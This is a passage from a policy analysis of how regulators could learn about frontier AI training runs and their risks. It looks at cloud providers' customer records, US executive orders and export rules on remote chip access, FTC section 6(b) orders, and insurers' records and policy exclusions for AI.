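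1. Developers often train with 16-bit operations. Dividing 15,832 by 16 gives a peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second.
2. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, each H100 performs about 396 trillion useful operations per second.
3. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so each chip performs about 3.08 × 10^21 operations in that time.
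4. Dividing 10^26 by 3.08 × 10^21 gives about 32,500 chips.

A provider would bill that as about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. The chips alone would draw up to about 23 megawatts, since an H100 uses as much as 700 watts. A provider could hardly overlook such a customer, and would normally know about the reservation before the training began. That early notice is perhaps the most useful thing a provider could give a regulator, since an insurer may not hear of the model until the developer wants to sell it.

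The figure of 32,500 chips depends on assumptions that the provider may be unable to check. At 30% utilisation the customer would need about 43,000 chips, and at 50% about 26,000. An H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit operations, which halves the number of chips needed. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so about 14,300 of them would do the same work.

The provider can still rule some customers out. Even at full speed, H100s need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision, so a customer who used fewer cannot have performed that many at that precision. A regulator would therefore do better to demand an itemised list of chips, quantities and dates than to ask which customers trained a model above 10^26 operations. A provider's officer could swear to the list from billing records, and the regulator could apply its own assumptions about utilisation.

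### Attempts to write the idea into law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, adopted much of this thinking. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests.

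The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. This applied whether the owner rented the cluster out or used it itself, so it covered owners that rules written only for cloud providers would miss.

But the order set the cluster threshold high, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 101,000 chips. The 32,500 chips in the calculation above could train a frontier model in three months but would not have counted as a reportable cluster. The developer would have had to report the model, but the government would have had no matching report from the owner of the chips.

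In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department had begun using the act to compel reports from developers. That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have finalised its proposal.

#### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

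A separate part of the order dealt with foreigners who rented American computers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for this in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to run a customer identification programme and make sure that their foreign resellers did too. They would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, identified its beneficial owners, and certified every year that the programme was up to date.

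A cloud provider would have had to report a foreign customer's transaction within 15 days if it could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyber attacks. The report would have covered the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. The provider could take most of this from its own records, but it would have had to ask the customer about security and pass on whatever the customer said.

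Heim and colleagues, who used the order as their case study, recommended extending such checks to American customers, because domestic developers can also create safety risks. Omitting these customers left a large gap, since several of the leading developers are American. The order's interim definition was also narrow, covering a foreign customer's model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the 10^20 size. This duty would therefore not have applied to the run on 32,500 H100s either.

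The department does not appear to have issued a final rule since the proposal's comment period closed in April 2024. It proposed the duty to report training runs under Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The identification programme is also based on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers renting American servers, so the department could probably still finalise that part of the proposal.

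#### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a version in August 2024 that did not depend on the customer's nationality. Senate Bill 1047 is best known for its duties on developers, but it also covered anyone operating a computing cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

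- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer gained access, with dates and times;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was running.

The questions about purpose and intention covered information that a provider can't see in its billing records. Investigators could later have compared the customer's written answers with what the customer did. The log of access times would have helped mainly after an incident, when investigators needed to know who had controlled the machines.

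Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Senate Bill 53, the frontier AI law California adopted in 2025, left out the duties on cluster operators, and New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers. No American law now in force appears to require cloud providers to routinely tell the government when an American customer is training a frontier model.

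### What the Federal Trade Commission obtained

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, already has a power much closer to a sworn disclosure demand. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to answer specific questions in writing, and it can require the answers to be under oath. It can do this even if the company has no FTC licence and is not suspected of breaking the law. Wilfully making a false statement in a required report is a crime.

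On 25 January 2024 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies had 45 days to answer questions about the terms of their agreements, the reasons for them, their influence on product releases, any rights of oversight, and competition for inputs such as compute. Because the FTC questioned both sides of each partnership, it could compare the provider's account with the developer's.

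The FTC's staff published a report on the answers in January 2025. The cloud providers had acquired significant rights to equity or revenue in the developers, and some consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had committed to spending much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The partners also shared technical and financial information. The staff warned that the partnerships could give the providers sensitive information that other companies lacked, make it harder for the developers to switch providers, and affect rivals' access to compute and engineers.

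The FTC had asked about competition, and its staff report contains little about dangerous capabilities or safeguards. Its finding about shared information is still valuable to a regulator interested in safety. A provider that only rents out chips sees chip-hours and power use. One that is also an investor and technical partner may know about the developer's plans and models, so it could answer questions that the first could not. It also has more to lose if its partner gets into trouble, which makes it less likely to volunteer anything damaging.

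This is a good reason to require the answer under oath and to question both companies. It is less clear how often the FTC could do this for safety questions. A question about who controls the release of a model fits a competition study, but one about whether the model could help design a weapon would need a different justification, perhaps the FTC's consumer protection powers. The process was also slow. The public report came nearly a year after the orders, although the FTC's staff had the companies' answers sooner.

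### The November 2026 export rule

The US government has gone furthest in questioning data centres about their customers through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while the bureau collects comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

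The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule to close the gap that had worried Egan and Heim. Companies based in China could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, and its purpose is to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, so its authority to issue the rule is open to dispute.

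#### The threshold

The rule concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, such companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips concerned.

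A data centre exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96) or, according to National Law Review, 334 B200s. The threshold is based on capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses the chips or how much work the chips do. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

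Chips count together if they are in one data centre or in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The links can be digital, so two distant sites may count as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators to assess whether their sites meet this definition.

#### Looking past the direct customer

A Chinese company could try to avoid the rule by having someone else rent the chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a company in a restricted country, takes part in such training, or provides that company with models. If a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company, the data centre needs to know who the model is for as well as where the start-up is based.

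This makes purpose relevant, at least in a limited sense, because the data centre has to find out for whom its customer is training the model, though not what the model can do. Katten recommends that providers ask customers to state their uses, including model training, and sign contracts that ban resale to companies from restricted countries and let the provider audit and suspend the customer. A provider that followed this advice would know more about its customers than it could learn from its invoices.

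#### What happens when a data centre will not answer

The supplier carries most of the burden. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, it must obtain enough information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership by people or companies in the restricted countries.

If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" in export law already includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

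In practice, a data centre that withholds its customer information may find that nobody will sell it chips without a licence. The reinsurers that DFS questioned about Iran faced similar pressure, because they risked losing their certification. BIS creates this pressure without licensing data centres as businesses. The pressure is weakest on a data centre that already has all the chips it needs, although it must itself obtain a licence if it later starts serving restricted-country companies above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Local law may also bar some foreign data centres from revealing their customers.

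#### What reaches the government

Private suppliers collect most of the customer information and keep it in case BIS asks for it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects suppliers to maintain records of the data centres' customer checks. BIS will learn more directly from licence applications. An earlier BIS rule in the Federal Register required certain applicants to list the remote users of their chips who had ties to seven named countries or Macau. A regulator might want a similar itemised disclosure about frontier developers.

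Suppliers also have to file information if they rely on an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. According to Katten, they must name the customer and give the aggregate TPP and the checks they performed. The exception does not cover systems that generate new text, images, video or software.

The rule's monthly reports cover shipments of chips, not cloud customers. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will divert them. A shipment to a company with an American headquarters or parent is exempt if the exporter reports it by the first business day of the next month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

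Adding up these reports would show how many advanced chips each American company was receiving in the five countries. If one developer had received 40,000, BIS could infer from the reports that it was able to train a frontier model there, but not whether it had done so.

#### Why the rule does not find dangerous models

Whether the rule covers a customer depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. The rule covers a Chinese bank that rents 758 H100s in Malaysia to train a harmless customer-service chatbot, but not an American developer that rents 100,000 H100s in Norway to train a model with serious hacking abilities, unless the developer is working for a company headquartered in a restricted country or supplying one with models.

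The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, National Law Review notes, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. It does not apply even when a Chinese company rents from a data centre in Virginia. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have filled part of that gap by covering the foreign customers of American providers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by citing the danger that restricted countries could use advanced models for weapons, espionage and cyber attacks. For that purpose, who uses a model may well matter more than the model's details. A safety regulator could use the same procedure with a different criterion. For example, it could make a supplier ask each data centre for a list of customers who use more than 10 million chip-hours a year, whatever their nationality, and treat a refusal as a reason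 to stop selling. That would probably need new legislation, since the rule depends on the export and later use of controlled goods.

### Would efficiency make the threshold obsolete?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. A developer could then train it in 90 days on about 3,250 H100s instead of 32,500, and a provider looking only for customers using 32,500 would not report it.

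Egan and Heim reply that the government should reassess the threshold periodically, in consultation with industry. The case for doing so depends on the threshold's purpose. If the government wants to know who is training the most capable models, improving efficiency is less of a problem, because the leading developers also benefit from it and usually still use the most compute. The threshold may even need to rise as budgets grow. But to identify everyone who can train a model with a particular dangerous ability, the government would have to lower the threshold as efficiency improves, and each reduction would cover more customers who have nothing to do with that ability.

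As the threshold falls, the proposal therefore gradually loses one of its main attractions, which is that it affects few companies. Newsom's objection to Senate Bill 1047, that a specialised model may be dangerous well below any general threshold, is a further difficulty. Compute records can give early warning of new frontier models, but they are a poor way to track an ability once developers need little compute to reproduce it.

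### Could a developer split its training between providers?

A customer who wants to avoid attention could rent 11,000 H100s from each of three providers, and none of them would see a run of frontier size. Splitting the run would slow training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between distant data centres are slower than those inside one. Training methods that exchange results less often reduce the slowdown, so it would be unwise to rely on it to deter customers from splitting runs.

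A developer could avoid notice by splitting a training run between cloud providers, so Egan and Heim propose that providers collaborate with one another and with the government. Rival companies risk breaking competition law if they exchange information about customers, so Egan and Heim also want the government to publish guidance on what providers may share. It might be simpler for each provider to report only to the government, which would add up each customer's compute across providers. The government would have to set the reporting threshold well below the frontier threshold. If providers reported every customer who used a tenth of the compute needed for a frontier run, a developer would have to divide its run between more than ten providers to avoid being reported.

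The reports would also have to name each customer's ultimate parent, since a developer could otherwise rent through subsidiaries. Totals from each provider would be of little use, as with insurers that cover the same developer. The BIS rule looks to the ultimate parent of a corporate group, but it adds up chips only across linked data centres. A company from a restricted country could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected providers without exceeding the threshold at either. If it then connected the two groups of chips to train one model, BIS could argue that the data centres had become linked.

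### What if the developer owns the data centre?

Google and Meta run their own data centres. When such a company trains a model on its own machines, there may be no outside firm with a contract, invoice or other record of the work. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule that applied only to sales of compute would miss some of the largest training runs, while covering smaller developers that have to rent.

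Egan and Heim suggest defining "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies that use their compute internally, though they say the question needs more research. Heim and colleagues say a company should not be able to avoid the duties by classing its use as internal. Executive Order 14110 similarly applied its cluster duty to anyone who possessed a large enough cluster.

These definitions would close the legal gap, but they would not restore the second source. When Google's cloud business reports on a model trained by Google's AI researchers, Google is still reporting on itself. Such a report could be useful, especially if an officer had to swear to it, but a regulator could get the same information by asking the developer.

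The partnerships that the FTC studied fall in between. Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies, so a regulator could catch a false statement by one by checking it against the other's answers. But Microsoft profits when OpenAI does well. For an integrated company like Google, the regulator would have to ask the firms that sell it chips and electricity. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so there are fewer sellers to ask. An electricity company can see how much power a data centre uses, but not which of Google's projects is using it.

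## The case for asking insurers

A developer with its own data centres can train a model without any cloud provider seeing the work. But it may still want an insurer to cover part of the cost if the model causes harm, and the insurer will ask questions before agreeing.

Insurers lose money when they undercharge dangerous customers, so they have a reason to find out how dangerous each customer is. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers of AI risks often run simulations to see how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to a "de facto audit" of the technology. A regulator that obtained the results would learn something about the model without testing it.

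Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a prominent supporter of this view. *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that insurers could push AI companies towards safety standards and audits, much as fire insurers once did for buildings. His company's business is AI insurance, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion.

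Mondaq reports that some people in government and the industry oppose shielding AI developers from lawsuits, because the threat of paying damages makes developers manage their risks. A shield would also make insurers less useful to a regulator, since developers would have less reason to buy cover.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubted that insurers generally have the ability or the incentive to make their policyholders safer. A regulator that only wants information can accept much of this criticism and still ask insurers, because an insurer may know a lot about a risk without doing anything to reduce it. But policy limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to learn about the risk.

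Suppose a developer buys $50 million of cover. Each year it has a 5% chance of facing a $5 million claim over a chatbot's bad advice, and a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. On average, the bad advice costs the insurer $250,000 a year. The disaster costs everyone combined an average of $10 million a year, but it costs the insurer only $50,000 because the insurer stops paying at $50 million. The insurer therefore has five times as much reason to study the bad advice. Its records will probably be most detailed about frequent, moderate losses and least detailed about the catastrophes that most worry regulators of frontier AI.

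### What an insurer has on file

An insurer may have records about the developer itself and about businesses that use the developer's models.

| Record | What it could show about a frontier developer | What it could show about a business using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Products, revenue, past incidents and lawsuits, as the developer describes them | Which tasks the business gives to AI, and sometimes whose model it uses |
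| Underwriting questionnaire and tests | Safeguards, release procedures and any error rates the insurer measured | Whether staff check the model's work and what happens if it stops running |
| Limits and premium | The most the insurer could pay, and a rough sign of how risky it considers the developer | The same, which a regulator can add up across businesses that use one model |
| Exclusions | Harms the insurer refused to cover | Whether the policy covers AI losses, excludes them or doesn't mention them |
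| Notices of claims | Incidents and their dates, including some that never became public | Failures of the model in ordinary use |
| Reinsurance contracts | Who else would bear a loss | Whether many insurers rely on the same reinsurer |

The insurance application mostly contains what the developer chose to tell the insurer. It is still more reliable than a press release, because a material misstatement can let the insurer cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Premiums are harder to interpret, because a low one may mean that the insurer considers the developer safe or just that the insurer wants a well-known customer.

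Notices of claims are probably the most valuable records. Many liability policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, but they also cover later claims if the policyholder reported the incident during that time. A developer that expects a lawsuit therefore has a financial reason to report the incident early.

The notices from businesses are also useful because they don't come from the developer. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of a faulty AI transcription tool that leads a doctor to order the wrong dose. If several clinics notified their insurers about such errors, a regulator could check whether the clinics' tools used the same model, even if the developer had reported nothing.

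### Who covers developers, and for how much

Brokers told Hindustan Times that the largest AI companies have ordinary corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. Specialised cover is also available, but the amounts are small compared with the potential liabilities. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the biggest developers are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

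George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh Risk agreed that there was too little capacity, but said this was changing. Both men work for firms that would profit from a larger market, but the small policy limits support their claim that cover is scarce.

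Developers have to bear the rest of the risk themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a "captive", an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks. Both developers have grown a great deal since then, so the amounts may have changed.

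RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts insurers' responses to AI into exclusions, endorsements that change a policy's terms, affirmative cover that expressly includes AI losses, and silence. Exclusions have spread quickly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, published three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. As National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes them:

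- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, a category that includes defamation;
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury;
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The count indicates how widely insurers have prepared to exclude AI, but not how many policies contain an exclusion. One insurer may account for many of the filings because it filed the same wording in many states, and it doesn't have to use that wording for every customer. Excess line insurers generally don't have to file their wording.

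Some insurers have gone further than ISO. National Law Review reports that Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. Applied literally, it could deny cover to a firm whose supplier's supplier used AI. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

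Affirmative cover can be narrow as well. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems the policyholder can't explain. The second kind would be a problem for a frontier developer. Anthropic conceded in its stock market listing documents that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of their models.

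Despite the filings, most insurers' policies still contain no terms about AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Silent cover, which may pay for a loss because the policy neither includes nor excludes it, is therefore still common. It is also the hardest kind of cover for a regulator to measure, because an insurer may never have asked whether its customers use AI.

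### What exclusions and self-insurance hide

Once an insurer excludes AI losses, it has little reason to ask about them. The underwriter can drop questions about safeguards, the policyholder is less likely to report an AI incident, and the insurer needs no reinsurance for AI losses. The regulator also has less reason to question the insurer about AI on solvency grounds.

A regulator can still learn from the exclusion itself. If every insurer that examined a developer refused to cover it, the regulator would want to know why, and might find the reasons in the underwriters' notes. More often, though, the insurer will have excluded AI from thousands of policies at once without examining anyone. The regulator would then learn only that insurers were nervous about AI in general, which is already reported in the trade press.

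Self-insurance leaves even less to collect. If a developer just sets money aside for claims, no insurer has a file on it. A captive insurer does need a licence, but the developer owns it, so questioning it is much like questioning Google's cloud business about Google's own models. A captive may buy reinsurance from an independent company, which would then have a reason to investigate the developer.

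Insurers are most likely to exclude a risk, and developers to bear it themselves, when potential losses are enormous or nobody knows how to price them. A regulator would therefore find many insurance records about chatbots that give customers the wrong refund, but few about models that could help someone attack a power grid.

### What US regulators ask insurers now

The main set of questions is the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement from the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association. Twelve states, not including New York, tested it in 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* explains that the states planned to rely on their examination powers and could make participation mandatory, though some regulators assured insurers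 that the test would not be used to check compliance.

The draft supplement that the NAIC published for the trial, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), has four parts, called exhibits. Exhibit A lists an insurer's operations, from marketing and claims to reinsurance. For each operation, the insurer enters how many AI models it uses, how many directly affect consumers or have a material financial effect, and how many it introduced in the past year. The insurer describes how it governs its AI in Exhibit B, its high-risk systems in Exhibit C, and the data they use in Exhibit D. Exhibit A has no row for AI risks that the insurer has covered for its customers.

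Version 7.0, which the NAIC's working group released in November 2026, is narrower. Legal 500 reports that examiners can now leave out simple predictive models. The working group also dropped a separate question about agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and limited the data exhibit to high-risk models.

Regulators could learn a little about developers from one new question. Examiners may ask an insurer that uses an outside company's model how it gets enough evidence to monitor the model's risks, and how it learns of material changes or incidents. If dozens of insurers replied that their AI supplier had never told them about an incident, a regulator could compare those replies with the incidents it knew about. But the insurers would be answering as the developer's customers, so their replies would not cover the policies they had sold.

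The working group planned to put version 7.0 to a vote at the NAIC's fall meeting, which ran from 14 to 17 November, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). It is unclear whether members adopted it. Legal 500's article, dated the day after the meeting ended, still describes the vote as planned. Adoption would make the questions a common standard, but the exhibits are optional and each state would still need its own legal authority to demand answers.

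California is also surveying insurers. According to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026), the survey covers how insurers use and govern AI, what role outside vendors play and how AI affects insurers' operations. Responses are due on 30 December 2026, after a public workshop scheduled for 15 December. The state's insurance department plans to use the answers to decide whether consumers need more protection.

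Earlier surveys covered similar topics. In 2024, California asked more than 50 property and casualty insurers about automated tools for decisions such as underwriting and claims, according to JD Supra. In 2025, sixteen states used their examination powers to survey large health insurers about their use of AI (NAIC, 2025). Connecticut's proposal of December 2026 also covers insurers' own systems. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that insurers would need ways to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

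### Is anyone asking about the AI risks insurers cover?

An insurer could answer every question in the NAIC supplement truthfully without mentioning that it had sold a frontier developer $200 million of liability cover. The supplement and the surveys are about dependence and the treatment of consumers, and none appears to include a question about which AI risks the insurer has underwritten.

The closest thing to an exception is California's rule on long-term solvency, which the state finalised on 27 October 2026. An early draft, the California Department of Insurance's *Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025), would have required insurers based in the state with more than $50 million in annual US premiums to document emerging risks to their underwriting, investments or operations, including risks from new technology and litigation. They would also have had to describe how they assess opportunities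 to offer new insurance products for emerging technologies, and make projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050.

An insurer with large AI liability policies would arguably have had to discuss them under that draft. But it would have decided for itself which risks were material, and it could have discussed them in general terms without naming a developer or listing a policy. The draft listed cyber security and large datasets among its technology risks but did not name AI. The California Department of Insurance later said in *‘Resilience is a global responsibility’* (2026) that the rule would address AI too. It also described its financial oversight of insurers as confidential, so other states' regulators might not see what Californian insurers write.

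State regulators receive the exclusions that insurers file, so they know the wording but not which policyholders have accepted it. For cyber insurance, the NAIC has collected premiums, policy counts and claims from each insurer since the 2015 reporting year. Collecting similar data on AI coverage would be an inexpensive improvement, but it would still produce only totals.

### A schedule for the missing question

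A regulator could fill the gap by sending a short schedule to every authorised insurer that sells liability or cyber cover, naming the developers and models that interest it. Each insurer would list its policies in force on a set date that have a limit of at least $5 million and cover either a named developer or a business that the insurer knows depends on a named model. The following version is only an illustration.

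| Item | What the insurer would enter | Why the regulator would want it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policyholder | Legal name, ultimate parent and policy number | To find policies held by the same group |
| 2. Cover | Line of business, start and end dates, limit and amount already paid | To calculate what the insurer could still lose |
| 3. AI terms | "Included", "excluded" or "silent", with the clause | To measure silent cover separately |
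| 4. Model | Developer and model, or "not known" | To add up policies that depend on one model |
| 5. Source of item 4 | Application, test, public information or other | To judge how reliable the answer is |
| 6. Safety evidence | A list of any test results or incident reports on file | To decide which documents to request |
| 7. Inspection | Any right to inspect the policyholder's AI safeguards, and how often the insurer used it in three years | To see whether the insurer checks what it hears |
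| 8. Notices | Date and nature of each AI incident that the policyholder reported in three years | To compare with developers' own reports |
| 9. Reinsurance | Share passed on, and to whom | To find reinsurers with large combined exposures |

Items 1, 2 and 9 should be in an insurer's ordinary records. Item 3 requires someone to read the policies, although insurers that use standard wording could sort most of them automatically. Item 4 is the most difficult, because a business may buy software without knowing which model it runs on, and the vendor may change models during the policy. A regulator should expect many entries of "not known". Those entries would still be useful, because they would show that the insurer can't measure its accumulation, which is the amount it could lose if one model's failure led to claims on many policies.

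As with the 2013 letters about Iran, an insurer that had never looked could return an empty list. To reduce this problem, the request would include a covering question about how the insurer searched, how many policies it checked and how many it left out. An officer can properly affirm the answers under section 308 because they concern the insurer's own conduct. Policies written by a foreign affiliate would need separate treatment.

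### Forty policies and one model

An invented example illustrates the case for listing policies individually. Suppose 40 businesses rely on the same model, and each has a policy with a limit of $25 million. A bank uses the model to answer customers, a hospital group to write up consultations, and a software company to write code. Five insurers have each sold eight of these policies. If one fault in the model led to a full payout on every policy, the insurers would together owe $1 billion (40 × $25 million).

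| Line of business | Policies that depend on the model | Their combined limits | Limits of all policies in the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | 14 | $350 million | $9 billion |
| Cyber | 12 | $300 million | $20 billion |
| General liability | 8 | $200 million | $50 billion |
| Directors and officers | 6 | $150 million | $12 billion |
| Total | 40 | $1 billion | $91 billion |

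A regulator that collected only totals by line would see the last column, which does not show that a model matters. Asking for AI-related policies in each line would help, but the regulator still could not tell whether they depended on one model or twenty. The insurers could not see the problem either, since each would know only about its own $200 million.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told state regulators in August that insurers that use AI may each see only their own dependence on a provider, while a weakness at that provider could affect many insurers at once (NAIC, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2026). RAND identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines of business.

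The accumulation matters because it makes a very large loss in a single year more likely. If each of the 40 policies has a 1% chance of a full payout in a given year, the insurers should expect to pay $10 million a year between them, whether or not the policies depend on the same model. If the failures are independent, the chance of five or more payouts in a year, costing at least $125 million, is about 1 in 20,000. If one fault would trigger every policy, the chance of a $1 billion loss in a year is 1 in 100. An insurer that had set its premiums and reserves for independent failures could be in serious trouble.

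Reinsurance can concentrate the loss further. If all five insurers had passed half of their risk to the same reinsurer, each would still have $100 million at stake and the reinsurer would have $500 million. The regulator could learn this from item 9 of the schedule, even if it had no power to question the reinsurer.

The $1 billion is the most the insurers could pay, and a real event would probably cost them much less. A fault that ruins medical notes may not affect a bank's chatbot, and some policies may exclude AI. The regulator could use the list to test more specific events, such as a week-long outage or a security flaw in code the model wrote, and estimate which of the 40 policies would pay out for each.

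### What repeated questions about cyber cover achieved

British supervisors spent several years asking insurers about a similar problem. Property and liability policies written before cyber attacks were common often did not mention them, so insurers could have to pay for attacks they had never priced. According to National Law Review, insurers eventually replaced this "silent cyber" cover with exclusions and specialised cyber policies, and the same pattern is repeating much faster with AI.

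In July 2017 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, told firms it expected them to identify, measure and manage their silent cyber risk. That risk had become much more concrete the month before, when the NotPetya attack spread around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for the damage under its property policies. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023.

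The PRA questioned firms again in 2018 and published its findings in January 2019. For some lines of business, insurers' estimates of their exposure ranged from nothing to the full limits of their policies. Differences that large suggest some firms had not worked out what they had insured. A regulator that had asked only one insurer, or asked only once, could easily have accepted a badly wrong answer. The PRA told firms to produce action plans with dates for reducing their unintended exposure.

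In July 2019 Lloyd's of London went further and required every policy in its market to state clearly whether it covered cyber losses. It phased in the requirement between January 2020 and July 2021. Within about four years of the PRA's 2017 statement, a large part of the London market had moved from policies that didn't mention cyber losses to policies with explicit terms. The supervisors were not solely responsible for this change, because the cost of NotPetya had also given insurers a reason to change their wording.

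This is encouraging evidence that repeated questions can make insurers examine and clarify their own exposure. There is little reason to think the questions made policyholders' computers safer. Many insurers removed the ambiguity by excluding cyber losses, which left businesses to buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves.

Questions about AI could have the same side effect. An insurer that has to report its silent AI cover to a regulator may decide to exclude AI at the next renewal. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers already appear to be preparing to do so. The exclusion would make the insurer safer, but the regulator would learn less about AI from its next answer. Commercial liability policies usually last a year, so a regulator that wants to know how much silent AI cover exists would do well to ask before most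 of them come up for renewal.

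## What banks and their supervisors can reveal

An insurer that excludes AI losses from its policies soon has little to report about AI. A bank can't withdraw from AI so easily, because it probably uses AI models in its own work and may have lent billions to companies that build data centres. Its supervisor can ask how much it could lose on those loans and how much it depends on particular models and cloud providers. Supervisors in Europe and the United States asked about both in 2026.

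### How much banks have lent

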